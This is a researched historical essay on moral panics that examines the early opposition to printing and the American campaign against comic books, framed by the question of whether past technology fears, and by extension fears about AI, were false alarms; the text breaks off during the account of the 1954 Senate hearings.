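# Moral panics over printing, comic books and Dungeons and Dragons, and why they are remembered as false alarms

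## What is a moral panic, and what would make one a false alarm?

People who think the dangers of artificial intelligence are overblown often argue that earlier fears about printing, comic books and role-playing games turned out to be wrong, so today's fears are probably wrong too. In the late fifteenth century some churchmen and scholars warned against the printing press. In the 1940s and 1950s American clergy, parents and at least one prominent psychiatrist blamed comic books for juvenile crime. In the 1980s campaigners linked Dungeons and Dragons, a tabletop game in which players act out characters in an imagined adventure, to suicide and devil worship.

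Sociologists, who coined the term "moral panic", use it for a surge of public alarm and condemnation, aimed at a group, product or practice, that an observer judges out of proportion to the threat. The threat itself may be real, although writers who cite these episodes often use the term as if it settled that nothing was wrong.

### Where the term comes from

The standard account of moral panics is the sociologist Stanley Cohen's *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972). Cohen studied the reaction to the Mods and Rockers, two British youth groups who scuffled at seaside resorts in the 1960s. The press coverage was heated, and one newspaper editor called the scuffles "without parallel in English history". Cohen saw a pattern in which people come to see a condition, episode or group as "a threat to societal values and interests". The mass media present it in stereotyped form, editors, bishops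 and politicians denounce it, and accredited experts offer diagnoses and cures. The condition, episode or group then fades from view, or gets worse and more visible. Some panics are remembered only in folklore, but others lead to changes in the law. Cohen called the people who are blamed "folk devils".

Nothing in that opening description says that the alarm is exaggerated. David Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, points out that Cohen did not define "panic" there and seems to have relied on the dictionary sense of a sudden and excessive fear. He also quotes a later book, *Policing the Crisis* (1978), in which Stuart Hall and colleagues made the excess an explicit test: the official reaction had to be "out of all proportion to the actual threat offered". In 1994 the sociologists Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda included the same test in a list of five criteria. Chas Critcher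 (2008), in *Moral Panic Analysis*, quotes them at length:

- Concern: people worry more than before about how some group behaves, and the worry shows up in opinion polls, press coverage and lobbying.
- Hostility: they treat the group as an enemy of respectable society.
- Consensus: society as a whole, or a good-sized part of it, agrees that the threat is real, serious and the group's fault.
- Disproportion: public concern exceeds what the objective harm would warrant.
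- Volatility: the alarm flares up suddenly and subsides as fast.

Cohen gives the same five features in his introduction to the 2002 third edition of his book. Garland adds two more. A moral panic has a moral side, with much public soul-searching, and the people who raise the alarm treat the offending behaviour as a symptom of wider decay. His example is a run of fatal shootings in London in early 2007, after which an opposition politician went on to discuss Britain's record on obesity, asthma and organ donation.

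Alarms about inventions fit this scheme only loosely. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, by the psychologist Amy Orben (2020), uses the narrower term "technology panic" for a period of intense public worry about a particular technology. Cohen would not call the scare over mad cow disease a moral panic, because people feared a disease more than they condemned anyone's conduct. Moral panics can also concern things that do real damage, so whether an alarm is a moral panic and whether it is false are separate questions.

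### Why everything depends on disproportion

Four of the five criteria describe how worried, angry and united the alarmed people are, and how quickly they lose interest. A justified outcry over a real atrocity could meet all four. Only disproportion compares the reaction with the threat, which is why Goode and Ben-Yehuda wrote, in a line that Critcher quotes, that the concept of moral panic "rests on disproportionality". Without evidence that the alarm exceeded the threat, calling an episode a moral panic means little more than that people were upset.

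Cohen mentions two ways to measure the gap. One is to compare the claim with more reliable information about the same problem. In his hypothetical example, about 200 people a year win asylum in Britain on false grounds, while newspapers say that bogus claimants are flooding the country. The method is sound, and it shows without any elaborate theory that "flooding" is the wrong word.

The other yardstick compares the problem with other problems. In *Moral Panics and Disproportionality*, Erich Goode (2008) applies it to the American alarm over the hallucinogen LSD. In 1966 the head of a New Jersey commission on narcotics called LSD the worst danger in America, ahead of even the Vietnam War. The next year the journal *Science* published a report that the drug damaged chromosomes. The press repeated the claim widely, but a detailed refutation in 1971 got far less attention. Meanwhile, alcohol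 was causing irreparable harm to unborn children, with no comparable outcry. Goode takes the contrast as a sign of panic about LSD. The chromosome story supports him because a specific claim was refuted. The comparison with alcohol is weaker evidence, since it could equally mean that people worried too little about drink. Goode notes that Americans later began to take drunk driving and alcoholism more seriously.

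For decades, critics have challenged disproportion as a criterion for moral panics. *Policing the Crisis*, by Hall and colleagues, was an early target because it described the British alarm over street robbery, or "mugging", as a moral panic. Garland recounts that in 1986 the criminologist P. J. Waddington disputed both their reading of the robbery statistics and their view of how people ought to respond to violent crime and its victims. In 2002, Benjamin Cornwell and Annulla Linders went further, arguing that the criterion is "virtually useless as an analytic guiding light" (quoted by Goode) because nobody can measure fear and danger on the same scale.

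Goode notes that these critics contradict themselves when they say that fear and danger cannot be compared, but also that the fear of LSD was proportionate to the danger. He then offers some clues that an alarm exceeds the danger: atrocity stories that prove false, rare outcomes that people cite as typical, reporters who do not check claims, words such as "epidemic" and "plague", and proposals to suspend constitutional guarantees.

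The charge of contradiction is fair, but some of the clues are stronger evidence than others. False atrocity stories bear directly on whether the harm occurred. Heated vocabulary mostly shows that people were frightened, since they would use words like "epidemic" about a real threat too. Goode says only that such signs make a panic possible or likely.

Two difficulties remain even where good figures exist. Garland observes that people in these disputes are usually arguing about a potential threat as well as present conduct, and nobody can count events that have not yet happened. They are also arguing about morals, and an observer who can count robberies has no special authority to say whether a robbery deserves outrage.

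The label also comes from onlookers, since people in the middle of a moral panic seldom think they are in one. Using the term expresses an onlooker's disbelief, and onlookers choose where to direct it. Garland's best example is the reaction to the attacks of September 11, 2001. He thinks it met every criterion, yet several experts on moral panics declined to use the term when a journalist asked them about it six months later. Garland suspects that they found it indecent to be sceptical in front of so much grief. Within a few years other writers were calling the response a gigantic moral panic. By then tempers had cooled and people knew more about how many further attacks had followed, and it is hard to say which did more to change the verdict.

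Scepticism about moral panics can also mislead, even when earlier cases make it reasonable. Philip Jenkins had spent a decade arguing that various social menaces were overblown, and he set out to show the same about child pornography on the internet. After investigating, he reported in 2001 that the problem was real and neglected.

### Three questions inside one word

People who call an episode a panic tend to answer three questions at once: whether the prediction was true, whether the harm was as bad as claimed, and whether the benefits of the response outweighed its drawbacks. The answers can differ, so anyone arguing from history needs to make clear which one they are relying on.

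*Moral Panics* (Goode and Ben-Yehuda, 2009) describes methamphetamine as a harmful drug that became the subject of a scare. Warnings that it would hurt its users were correct, but the claim that trying it meant "instant addiction" was exaggerated. Whether any particular drug law did more good than harm is a separate question.

Garland accepts that some of the alarm about child abuse since the 1980s was overblown, and that activists in some American cities were so successful that men were advised never to touch a child in public. But the abuse was real, and he allows that the initial panic may have forced a neglected problem onto the political agenda. An exaggerated warning can lead to a response that is worthwhile on balance. People can also foresee a danger correctly and then respond in a useless or cruel way.

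Evidence that the campaign against comic books ruined publishers does not prove that the comics were harmless; that has to be shown separately.

### Four ways an alarm can end

A false alarm here means a warning whose predicted harm would not have occurred even if nobody had acted on it. The absence of a disaster cannot establish this, because we would need to know what would have happened if nobody had acted. Alarms that later look foolish may have ended in any of four ways.

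- The harm never existed. In the 1980s and early 1990s many people in the United States and Britain believed that secret satanic cults were torturing and killing children. Goode and Ben-Yehuda conclude from the available evidence that the cult abuse did not take place. The response was real enough: Garland wrote in 2008 that people were still in prison because of it.
- People averted the harm. The usual candidate is the "Y2K" fault, which threatened computers that stored years as two digits and might misread 2000 as 1900. Goode and Ben-Yehuda list it among overblown worries because the problems that followed were minor and scattered. But programmers had spent years repairing software before the date, and minor, scattered problems are also what successful repairs would leave behind.
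- The harm happened, but later generations do not mind it. In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in the cinema. Orben remarks that many parents today would be delighted if radio drama took the place of their children's phones. Children did give hours of their week to the radio, as the worriers said. Parents have since changed their minds about whether that is bad.
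- Nobody ever tested the claim. Britain restricted horror comics by law in 1955 after a campaign in which, according to Goode and Ben-Yehuda, no one produced any systematic evidence that the comics corrupted children. That is a serious charge against the campaigners. It does not show that the comics had no effect, because a claim without evidence may still be true.

An alarm is certainly false only if the harm it warned about never existed. An alarm based on an untested claim might be false, while one about a harm that was averted is by definition a true alarm. Decades later, however, these cases look much the same, because old newspapers show that people were worried and life went on anyway.

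Sometimes the record allows a firmer judgement. In 1976 American officials feared a deadly outbreak of swine flu and vaccinated about a quarter of the population before abandoning the programme as unnecessary. No pandemic came, although three-quarters of the population had not been vaccinated, so vaccination is a poor explanation for its absence. Historians can look for similar evidence in other cases by comparing people or places that heeded a warning with those that ignored it. Where everyone took precautions, or nobody recorded what happened to those who did not, the question of whether the alarm was false may have to stay open.

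Printing, comics and Dungeons and Dragons do not all suit the term equally well. Cohen's description gives a large part to the mass media, which hardly existed when the first critics of print took up their pens, whereas the two American cases come much closer to his pattern. In outline, the three run as follows:

- 1450s: Johannes Gutenberg prints books with movable metal type in the German city of Mainz.
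- 1492: Johannes Trithemius, a German abbot, writes a defence of copying books by hand.
- 1940: The writer Sterling North attacks comic books in the *Chicago Daily News*.
- 1954: The psychiatrist Fredric Wertham publishes *Seduction of the Innocent*, a US Senate subcommittee holds hearings, and in October comic book publishers adopt the Comics Code, a set of rules on content.
- 1974–1983: Dungeons and Dragons goes on sale in 1974, and in 1983 Patricia Pulling, whose son had killed himself the year before, founds the campaign group Bothered About Dungeons and Dragons (BADD).

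## What did critics of early printing fear, and did it happen?

Johannes Gutenberg's printed Bible was on sale in Mainz by 1455. By 1470 an Italian scholar, Niccolò Perotti, was complaining that printed books had so many mistakes that it would have been better never to print them. *The war against printing*, by the historian Alexander Lee in Engelsberg Ideas, collects this and other early protests, most of them from people who copied, edited or taught from books. These and later critics feared that printing would put scribes out of work, fill the world with bad texts, corrupt readers, spread heresy, and produce more books than anyone could read. The protests were few, but much of what the critics feared happened, some of it on a scale that nobody in 1470 imagined.

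### What the critics wrote

The fiercest attack on early printing came from Venice. Sometime between August 1473 and December 1474, Filippo de Strata, a friar and scribe on the island of Murano, sent a Latin address in verse to the Doge, the city's chief magistrate. He asked the Doge to do away with the presses. History of Information's *Scribe Filippo de Strata's Polemic Against Printing* gives the whole text in English.

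De Strata complains that printers have driven him and other respectable scribes from their homes, and that they sell so cheaply that "a true writer dies of hunger". He says they print the Roman love poets Tibullus and Ovid, from whom young girls learn to sin, and that uneducated men buy a few books and pass themselves off as doctors after three years. He also insists that the city has never had so few books, or so few people who want them, which seems to contradict his complaint that printers are flooding the market.

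De Strata sent the address with a present, some lives of the saints that he had translated into Italian, abridged and written out by hand, and he hoped for something in return. In the closing lines he invites the Doge to see from this goose-quill book how far truth is from falsehood. The best-known attack on printing was therefore also an advertisement for handwritten books, though De Strata could still have been right about his trade. Its most famous line is usually quoted as saying that the pen is a virgin and the press a whore, but in the full translation he calls writing itself "a maiden with a pen, a harlot in print".

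Delloso (2015), in *Litre de stampa son caliginose*, studied three further texts in de Strata's own hand and found him worrying that errors in sacred books could distort God's word. He also thought that pupils absorb a text only by copying it out. According to Lee, he feared too that the ignorant might start interpreting the Bible for themselves. Ordinary people had relied on priests to explain it while it was in Latin and expensive, but printers were now selling it in rough Italian translations.

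Johannes Trithemius hardly deserves to be listed beside de Strata as an enemy of the press, though he often is. He was the Benedictine abbot of Sponheim in Germany, and a collector who expanded his monastery's library from 48 books to about 2,000. In 1492 another abbot, Gerlach of Breitbach, asked him for something that would persuade monks to keep copying manuscripts. Trithemius wrote *De laude scriptorum* ("In Praise of Scribes"), and only one of its sixteen chapters is about printing. Benecchi (2024) edited the text and translated it into French in *Édition, traduction et commentaire du De laude scriptorum de Jean Trithème*.

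In that chapter he imagines a monk asking why he should wear himself out copying when a modest sum now buys a whole library. Trithemius answers that writing on parchment can last a thousand years, while a printed book, being made of paper, is unlikely to last more than two hundred, though he leaves posterity to judge. He adds that printers will never print everything, that nobody can find or afford all the books they do print, and that they neglect spelling and ornament. He concludes that a devoted scribe should also copy useful printed books so that they survive.

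Elsewhere the treatise is mostly about how copying benefits the copyist. Trithemius argues that it uses his time well, trains his mind, kindles his devotion and earns him a reward in heaven. He tells of a diligent monk whose brethren dug up his body years after his death and found that it had rotted to the bone, except for the three fingers that had held the pen. This argument would hold even if printers made perfect books, because a monk who stopped copying would still give up a spiritual exercise.

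Trithemius then had *De laude scriptorum* printed at Mainz in 1494. The printer, Peter von Friedberg, produced 53 editions in all, 19 of them works by Trithemius. Some historians have still read the treatise as an attack on printing. Benecchi finds that reading too simple because Trithemius later wrote warmly about Gutenberg's invention. In *A Monastic Dilemma Posed by the Invention of Printing*, Brann (1979) counts him among the most vigorous advocates of printing in the Renaissance.

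Complaints about too many books came in the next century. In 1545 the Swiss scholar Conrad Gessner published a huge catalogue of all known books. Its preface deplored a "confusing and harmful abundance of books" and called on kings, princes and the learned to deal with it. The historian Ann Blair (2003), in *Reading Strategies for Coping With Information Overload ca. 1550-1700*, pairs him with the French scholar Adrien Baillet. In 1685 Baillet feared that the growing mass of books would return Europe to the barbarism that followed the fall of Rome, unless someone separated the books worth keeping from the rest. He was introducing nine volumes of his own half-finished collection of judgements on authors. Like de Strata, Gessner and Baillet had something to sell, in their case more printed books.

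Church authorities at first welcomed the press and used it to print indulgences, ordinances, papal bulls and propaganda for a crusade against the Turks, as the economist Jared Rubin (2012) points out in *Printing and Protestants*. In 1487 Pope Innocent VIII issued a bull requiring printers to get church approval for what they printed. In 1515 Leo X demanded prior approval everywhere and threatened offenders with excommunication, fines and the burning of their books. In his bull, Leo praised printing as an art perfected with God's help that lets people own many books at little cost, but complained that some printers sold works containing errors of faith and slanders against people of rank. In 1559 Paul IV published the first Roman Index of Forbidden Books, which the Church did not abolish until 1966. These popes meant to license the press, not to get rid of it as de Strata had wanted.

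### Complaints without a panic

Early printing fits Goode and Ben-Yehuda's five criteria for a moral panic poorly, and one of them, consensus, is missing altogether. In 1468 the bishop Giovanni Andrea de Bussi called printing a "holy art" that would let even the poorest man build a library. Bernardino da Feltre, a Franciscan friar, thought God had shed so much light through print that nobody had an excuse for sin any longer. Another admirer ranked its inventors with whoever discovered how to bake bread. According to Delloso, de Strata was the first member of the Church to attack printing, at a time when Church leaders welcomed it.

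There is little sign of volatility either. The complaints run from 1470 to 1685 and change subject over that time, without suddenly flaring up or dying down. De Strata did show hostility, describing foreign printers as drunkards who guzzle wine and bray, but he was also hostile to many other things, including the French and organ music in church.

Meanwhile, printing spread quickly. Venice got its first press in 1469, and printers there had brought out 176 editions by the time de Strata wrote. By 1500 the city had produced more than 4,000 editions from almost 150 presses, and 60 of Europe's 100 largest cities had a press. Estimates of how many volumes had been printed across Europe by then range from nearly eight million, a figure Rubin cites, to about 20 million (Fourie, *What is an Incunabulum?*). Even the lower figure is large for a continent that had previously copied every book by hand.

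The Doge took no notice of de Strata. Primary Sources on Copyright, an archive of historical documents, describes the Venetian trade as practically uncontrolled until 1515, when the state appointed the scholar Andrea Navagero to revise books before publication. His main job was to see that the texts were correct.

De Strata sent his address, in verse, to a possible patron along with a present, so it is weak evidence of what the public felt. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* nevertheless calls it a "public polemic" and opens with it as the first in a long line of failed protests. Only scattered grumbles survive from the first decades of printing, when the technology was being adopted very rapidly. Systematic censorship came later and was aimed at a particular enemy.

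### Did sultans or scribes hold the press back?

Two popular stories give the opponents of printing far more power than that. In one, Sultan Bayezid II forbade his Ottoman subjects to print, on pain of death, and his son Selim I renewed the ban in 1515. History of Information's *Sultan Bayezid II Prohibits Turks from Printing* presents this story as fact and dates the first ban to 1484, while other accounts say 1483 or 1485.

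Kathryn Schwartz, a historian of the Middle East, had come across many Ottoman decrees, but never the one said to have banned printing. "Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?" (2017) describes her search for it, which Blair (2023), her former teacher, later retraced. Schwartz found no text of any ban. She traced the citations to a French book of 1584, a century after the supposed decree, in which the priest and traveller André Thevet mentioned it without giving a source. Thevet knew no Arabic, and the real author of one of his travel books had sued him for taking the credit. He also wrote that the sultan forbade people to use printed books, which is not quite the same as forbidding them to print.

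Other evidence fits a ban poorly. Leber points out in *Dealing with Printing in Sixteenth-Century Constantinople* that Bayezid accepted a printed geography book as a gift from Florence in 1483, the year Thevet gives for the ban. Ten years later, Jewish refugees from Spain set up a press in the Ottoman capital, apparently without asking permission. In 1588, Murad III issued a decree to protect two Italian merchants who were importing printed books in Arabic, Persian and Turkish, after people had broken open their shipments. Count Luigi Ferdinando Marsigli, who dealt with the Ottomans for twenty years and spoke their language, denied outright that they prohibited printing. He wrote that the Turks did not print because they did not want to deprive the 90,000 copyists in Constantinople of their living.

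Some witnesses disagreed. Paul Rycaut, a seventeenth-century English diplomat, wrote that the Turks "absolutely prohibited" printing, partly to protect scribes and partly because learning would endanger their government. In *Printing banned by Islam?* (2009), the blogger Roger Pearse accepts that nobody has found a decree but thinks there was a ban in practice. In 1727 Sultan Ahmed III licensed a court official, İbrahim Müteferrika, to print in Istanbul, and Pearse takes the wording of the licence as a sign that nobody had been free to do so before.

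A request for a licence is weak evidence of an earlier ban, since printers in Christian Europe also sought privileges from their rulers. The slow growth of printing after the sultan approved it in 1727 is more telling. Müteferrika published fewer than twenty works before he died in the 1740s, and Ayalon, in *The Arabic Print Revolution*, dates the real beginning of printing in the empire's Turkish and Arabic-speaking lands to the following century. If a ban had been holding back many eager printers, lifting it should have led to more printing than this.

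Ahmed's licence to Müteferrika excluded theology, religious law, commentaries on the Koran and the traditions of the Prophet. Leber shows that Jews, Armenians and Greeks in the city mostly bought religious books, so the licence may have excluded the kinds of books most likely to sell. Some kind of restriction could therefore have mattered, but the claim that printing carried the death penalty has no support beyond Thevet and those who copied him.

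In an abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* (2023), Schwartz also objected to the question behind the legend. She argued that asking what took the Ottomans so long assumes that Europe's experience was the normal one. European writers liked the story of a ban because it seemed to show Eastern backwardness. Nineteenth-century Ottoman historians told the history of the press as a warning about too much religious influence.

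The other story, that scribes' guilds held back printing in Europe, is much easier to test. By 1480 presses were in use almost everywhere in Western Europe, and between 1500 and 1600 the number of printed volumes grew roughly tenfold. The economist Edoardo Campanella therefore cannot be right when he writes, in DT Next's *Age of disruption*, that printing was invented in 1440 but "did not become widely used until the eighteenth century" because the guilds obstructed it. Rubin mentions resistance in some places, such as France after the Reformation, and guilds may well have delayed some presses by a few years, but none delayed printing by three centuries. The date would fit Istanbul, where Marsigli did blame the interests of copyists, so someone may have confused the two stories.

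### What became of the fears

Scribes did lose their trade, though more slowly than de Strata suggests. Benedetto Brugnoli, a Venetian humanist, reckoned that twenty men could print more in a month than a hundred could copy in a year. By his estimate, each printer did the work of more than sixty scribes. Presses, together with cheaper paper and better ink, cut the price of books by around 85 per cent. Yet rich collectors went on commissioning manuscripts for decades, some because they found them more beautiful. Printing was also a precarious living, and only ten of the about one hundred firms that had worked in Venice by 1490 survived to the end of the century. Zacharias Callierges, a scribe from Crete, became a printer but went back to copying when his press failed.

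Nobody counted the scribes whom printing ruined, so their number is unknown. Hand-copying lasted in some settings for well over a century, but it stopped being the normal way to publish a book, as de Strata had feared.

Critics also had reason to fear bad texts. In 1471 a printer in Bologna issued the first edition of Ovid's works, which was full of errors. A far better edition came out in Rome a few months later, but readers treasured the Bologna edition because it was first and neglected the better one. Printing multiplied such errors, but copyists had been making them for centuries. Critics tended to leave out how bad manuscripts could be, though Trithemius was an exception. In his chapter on spelling, he attacks lazy scribes who corrupt the scriptures and asks what punishment they deserve if the Church excommunicates people who falsify a pope's letters.

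His forecast about paper was wrong. Friedberg's printed edition of *De laude scriptorum* survived for more than five hundred years, and Benecchi used it as the main basis for her own edition.

We can't tell whether printing corrupted its readers, as de Strata feared, because nobody at the time compared people who read Ovid with people who did not. The Venetian Senate sometimes banned or burned a book for the sake of decency, which shows that offensive books existed but not that they did any harm. If anything, the research on domestic life that Lee cites suggests that printing did not corrupt readers, since the books people owned most often were books of hours, collections of prayers for use through the day.

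De Strata was right, though, that ordinary people would get hold of learning he thought was meant for their betters. Over the following centuries, cheap books helped to raise literacy dramatically in Britain, the Netherlands, Germany and Sweden. He would have considered this harmful, but hardly anyone does now.

Overload was real too, but older than the press. In 1255 the friar Vincent of Beauvais, introducing an encyclopedia, already complained of "the multitude of books, the shortness of time and the slipperiness of memory". Printing brought the feeling to many more people, as Blair (2011) explains in *Too Much to Know*. Her figures give an idea of how fast private libraries grew. A French royal magistrate of the late fifteenth century typically owned about sixty books. A century later the essayist Michel de Montaigne, himself a former magistrate, had about a thousand, and in the early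 eighteenth century Montesquieu had more than three thousand.

Readers coped by refining tools that medieval scholars had invented, such as alphabetical indexes, dictionaries and collections of extracts. Gessner told readers of his book on animals to consult it from time to time, since reading it from beginning to end would be tedious. One owner of Erasmus's *Adages*, a collection of proverbs, found the printed list of topics so jumbled that he wrote out an alphabetical index to it. Some scholars then began to blame reference books and short cuts for a decline in learning.

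Baillet warned that a new dark age would come unless people sorted the books. People did sort them and the dark age never came, so his warning was not quite a false alarm. But they had been sorting books since the thirteenth century, and would probably have carried on without him.

### Presses and Protestants

Of the critics' fears, the spread of heresy came true most dramatically. In 1517, two years after Leo X's bull, Martin Luther circulated his Ninety-five Theses against abuses in the Church, and within a few years much of Germany had broken with the Roman Church. Between 1517 and 1520, Luther's thirty publications sold more than 300,000 copies. Luther called printing God's highest gift for carrying the Gospel forward, but Catholic authorities could take the same events as evidence that it was dangerous.

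Luther's sales do not prove that he needed the press. Cities with many readers, or with governments of their own, may have been quicker to welcome both printers and reformers, and might have turned Protestant without printing. To address this problem, Rubin collected data on whether cities in Central and Western Europe had a press by 1500 and whether they were Protestant in 1530, 1560 and 1600. He used each city's distance from Mainz as what economists call an instrument, something that affects the suspected cause and affects the outcome only through that cause. Gutenberg and his assistants had kept the craft of printing to themselves for about a decade, after which it spread outward from Mainz in rough circles, so nearby cities were more likely to get an early press. If distance from Mainz influenced religion only through presses, comparing near and far cities shows how presses affected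 the adoption of Protestantism.

By this method, having a press by 1500 made a city 52.1 percentage points more likely to be Protestant in 1530. The gap was 43.6 points in 1560 and 28.7 in 1600. In the version Rubin published in 2014, the estimate for 1600 is at least 29 points. Rubin thinks the effect faded because politics came to matter more and presses had become common everywhere.

The weak point in Rubin's argument is the assumption about distance from Mainz. Mainz lies in the middle of the German lands, so cities far from it were often also far from self-governing cities and from people who could read Luther in their own language. Rubin adjusts for other differences between cities, but he can adjust only for recorded ones. Cologne was one of the earliest centres of printing in the empire and stayed Catholic, so the link between printing and the Reformation should not be overstated.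 Pettegree and Hall (2004), in *The Reformation and the Book*, also doubt that the German pattern holds for the rest of Europe. Preachers made many of the converts, often from pulpits that the Church had given them.

Presses probably sped up the Reformation and helped it take hold in particular cities. Comparing cities cannot show whether it would have failed without presses, as earlier reform movements had, because printed pamphlets also reached places that had no press.

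It is also unclear how much censorship achieved. Rome's controls may have helped keep Italy Catholic, but they did not stop everything. *Antonio degli Albizzi and Lutheran propaganda in early seventeenth-century Italy* describes a letter from the secretary of the Roman Inquisition to the inquisitor in Bologna about a printed pamphlet, handed out by a merchant, that summarized the modern heresies.

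### City growth and witch trials

Early critics don't seem to have asked whether printing would make cities richer or bigger. The economist Jeremiah Dittmar, in *Information Technology and Economic Change* (2011), found that cities where printers set up before 1500 grew 60 per cent faster over the next century than otherwise similar cities. In his VoxEU summary, *Information technology and economic change*, he put the advantage at 21 percentage points of population growth, when the average city grew by 30 per cent.

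Dittmar compared how each group of cities was growing before and after the presses arrived. The printing cities had not been growing faster beforehand, which makes it less likely that printers had simply chosen cities that were already growing quickly. He also used distance from Mainz as an instrument, as Rubin did after him, which makes the two studies' results hard to separate. Rubin notes that if presses spread Protestantism, and if Protestantism encouraged growth by teaching people to read the Bible, as some economists believe, then part of the apparent effect of books on growth may be an effect of religion. City growth is also an imperfect measure of benefit, because some of the newcomers may have come from towns that shrank.

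A press's effect on a city depended partly on what it printed. Dittmar and Seabold studied how competition between printers affected the books they produced, using printers' deaths as a source of accidental changes in competition. Competition was associated with differences in content, and cities whose printers produced Protestant works were more likely to reform their institutions. De Strata's view that the market decided what people read had some basis.

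He did not foresee the darkest case, which was the printing of witch-hunting manuals. In about 1487 Heinrich Kramer, a Dominican inquisitor, published the *Malleus Maleficarum* ("Hammer of Witches"), a manual on how to identify, try and punish witches. Courts in Europe went on to execute some 45,000 people for witchcraft, most of them women. *Ideational diffusion and the great witch hunt in Central Europe* (2024), by the sociologist Kerice Doten-Snitker and two colleagues, compared the timing of witch trials in 553 Central European cities from 1400 to 1679 with the publication of such manuals. Cities were more likely to hold trials after a nearby press had published a manual, and also after neighbouring cities had held trials.

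This is weaker evidence of cause than Rubin's or Dittmar's. Printers published witch-hunting manuals where they expected to sell them, so local fear of witches could explain both the manuals and the trials. The worst persecutions also came after 1560, more than seventy years after Kramer's book first appeared, so the manuals alone cannot have been enough to cause them. But the pattern fits the manuals' purpose, which was to give magistrates a theory of witchcraft and instructions for acting on it. Once one court had followed the instructions, neighbouring courts could learn from its example.

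Kramer, a learned churchman, wrote his book in Latin and for a pious purpose. It was nothing like the love poetry that worried de Strata, who was himself a Dominican according to Lee and Delloso. The Church's first controls on printing were no better directed at books like Kramer's. Innocent VIII, who told printers in 1487 to submit their books for approval, had issued the bull that Kramer printed at the front of the *Malleus* as an endorsement.

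### Upheaval and gain

One common reading of this history is that the critics foresaw a real upheaval. Scribes lost their livelihoods, laymen read the Bible for themselves, and the Catholic Church lost its hold on half of Germany. The religious wars that followed had many causes besides print, but the Thirty Years' War alone killed several million people. Another common reading is that the gains from cheap books, wider literacy and faster-growing cities far outweighed the losses, and that Europe would have been much worse off if the Doge had done as de Strata asked. Lee comes close to holding both views, since he thinks the fears were not unjustified but that it is just as well they did not prevail.

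The two readings are compatible, because the first is about what printing would do and the second is about whether the result was worth having. De Strata's forecast was right about the damage but left out the benefits, which he had little reason to look for. Printing also harmed and benefited different people. A copyist who lost his work in 1475 got nothing from the growth of Venice or Augsburg a century later, and nobody compensated the women whom Kramer's readers burned. The people who now judge that it was all worthwhile inherited the libraries without suffering any of these losses.

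Even if printing did more good than harm, it does not follow that all the harm was unavoidable. Venice could have had its presses without the *Malleus*, and there were always options between printing everything and printing nothing. Navagero's checks on accuracy and Gessner's catalogue were both attempts to keep the benefits and reduce the harm.

De Strata predicted that printers would ruin the scribes, and the popes feared that unlicensed presses would spread heresy. Both happened, and most people today are glad of the changes.

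## Did comic books cause delinquency, and what did the campaign against them do?

American publishers put out at least 150 comic book titles in 1940 and over 650 in 1953, while average monthly circulation rose from about 17 million copies to 68 million. These are rough estimates from the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Comic Books and Juvenile Delinquency* (1955). Many publishers did not report their circulation, so the senators' staff assumed that each title had a print run of 300,000 and that half the copies sold. A comic cost ten cents, and children swapped and resold their copies. According to market surveys of the time, cited in the Illinois News Bureau's *BAM! WAP! KA-POW!*, more than 90 per cent of American children read comics.

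Crime and horror titles made up about a fifth of comic book output, or some 30 million copies a month. Publishers had started to aim rougher stories at young men home from the Second World War. There was no rating system, so a ten-year-old could buy the same comic as a soldier. Parents, clergy and police officers feared that these stories taught children how to commit crimes and made them want to.

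### From a newspaper column to the Senate

In 1940 Sterling North, a newspaper columnist and children's author, attacked comics in an article titled "A National Disgrace", which critics across the country took up. *The Eye Is the Window for the Soul* (Ash, 2025) traces the campaign further back, to Catholic groups that had been fighting "indecent literature" since the mid-1930s, and argues that the usual story, in which a single psychiatrist turns the country against comics, leaves out most of the people involved. One of them was Gabriel Lynn, whose pamphlet *The Case Against The Comics* (1944) examined 92 comic books and more than 1,000 newspaper strips for a link with delinquency. A Catholic publisher in Minnesota sold it to parents' groups for a few cents.

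In 1947 FBI director J. Edgar Hoover blamed the previous year's 108,000 juvenile arrests partly on the low moral standards of films, radio, newspapers and comics, according to *The "Red-Hot Thrill"* (2013). Towns began to restrict comic book sales, and *Comic Books* (Rhyne, 1948) urged local governments to stop this "literary menace" before it did more damage. In several cities people burned comics in public.

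Other critics were more discriminating. Jesse Murrell, a Methodist minister, founded a committee in Cincinnati that graded comics from "No Objection" to "Very Objectionable" and published the results in *Parents' Magazine*. In 1954 its reviewers marked down an issue of *Joe Palooka*, a boxing comic they otherwise thought very good, because of four frames in which the battered hero has a vision of a whipping.

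Fredric Wertham, a German-born psychiatrist who had held senior posts in New York, joined the argument in 1948. His research on the harm that segregation did to children later helped to end it in American schools. In 1946 he had opened the Lafargue Clinic in Harlem, where he treated mostly local teenagers for very low fees. A Crisis of Innocence's *Post-War Resurgence and the Arrival of Dr. Wertham* traces his case against comics to these patients. In "The Comics … Very Funny!", published in the *Saturday Review of Literature* and condensed in *Reader's Digest*, he described young offenders who read comics and wrote that juvenile violence and comic book sales had "gone hand in hand". He also claimed that 75 per cent of parents opposed comics and the rest were "either indifferent or misled by propaganda".

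Some publishers responded that July by adopting a six-point code. Only twelve major firms joined, and they published about a third of the comics on sale. The scheme had collapsed by 1950, but the remaining members kept printing its seal of approval on comics that nobody had checked.

Two congressional committees then looked into comics without finding much. In 1950 Senator Estes Kefauver's committee on organised crime sent a questionnaire to 64 public officials, eight experts on child guidance and ten comic book publishers. *The Fifth Horseman* (2013) recounts that most of those who replied rejected the link with delinquency. Hoover now doubted that taking comics away from children would reduce it. The Washington Post covered the replies in *Comic Books Held No Factor in Delinquency* (1950). However, the committee had collected opinions, some from people who sold comics, and Wertham complained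 that it had left out replies unfavourable to the industry. In 1952 the chairman of a New York State inquiry told a House committee that his group had tried and failed to prove that comics were connected with juvenile crime, and had only a "general feeling" that they were very bad for children.

Wertham published *Seduction of the Innocent* in April 1954, days before a Senate subcommittee on juvenile delinquency opened televised hearings in New York. The *New York Times* praised the book, but it sold only about 16,000 copies in its first six months, according to *Comic Books, Dr. Wertham, and the Villains of Forensic Psychiatry* (2020). The hearings reached far more people. Wertham told the senators that "Hitler was a beginner compared to the comic-book industry". The subcommittee's director described a story in which an orphan's foster parents turn out to be vampires, and the orphan becomes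 a werewolf and eats them. William Gaines, whose firm Entertaining Comics (EC) had published the story, testified that good taste was his only limit. Senator Kefauver then showed him an EC cover with a woman's severed head on it, and the two men argued about the blood. Most other experts disagreed with Wertham about comics and crime, according to *The Senate Comic Book Hearings of 1954* (Hastings, 2022).

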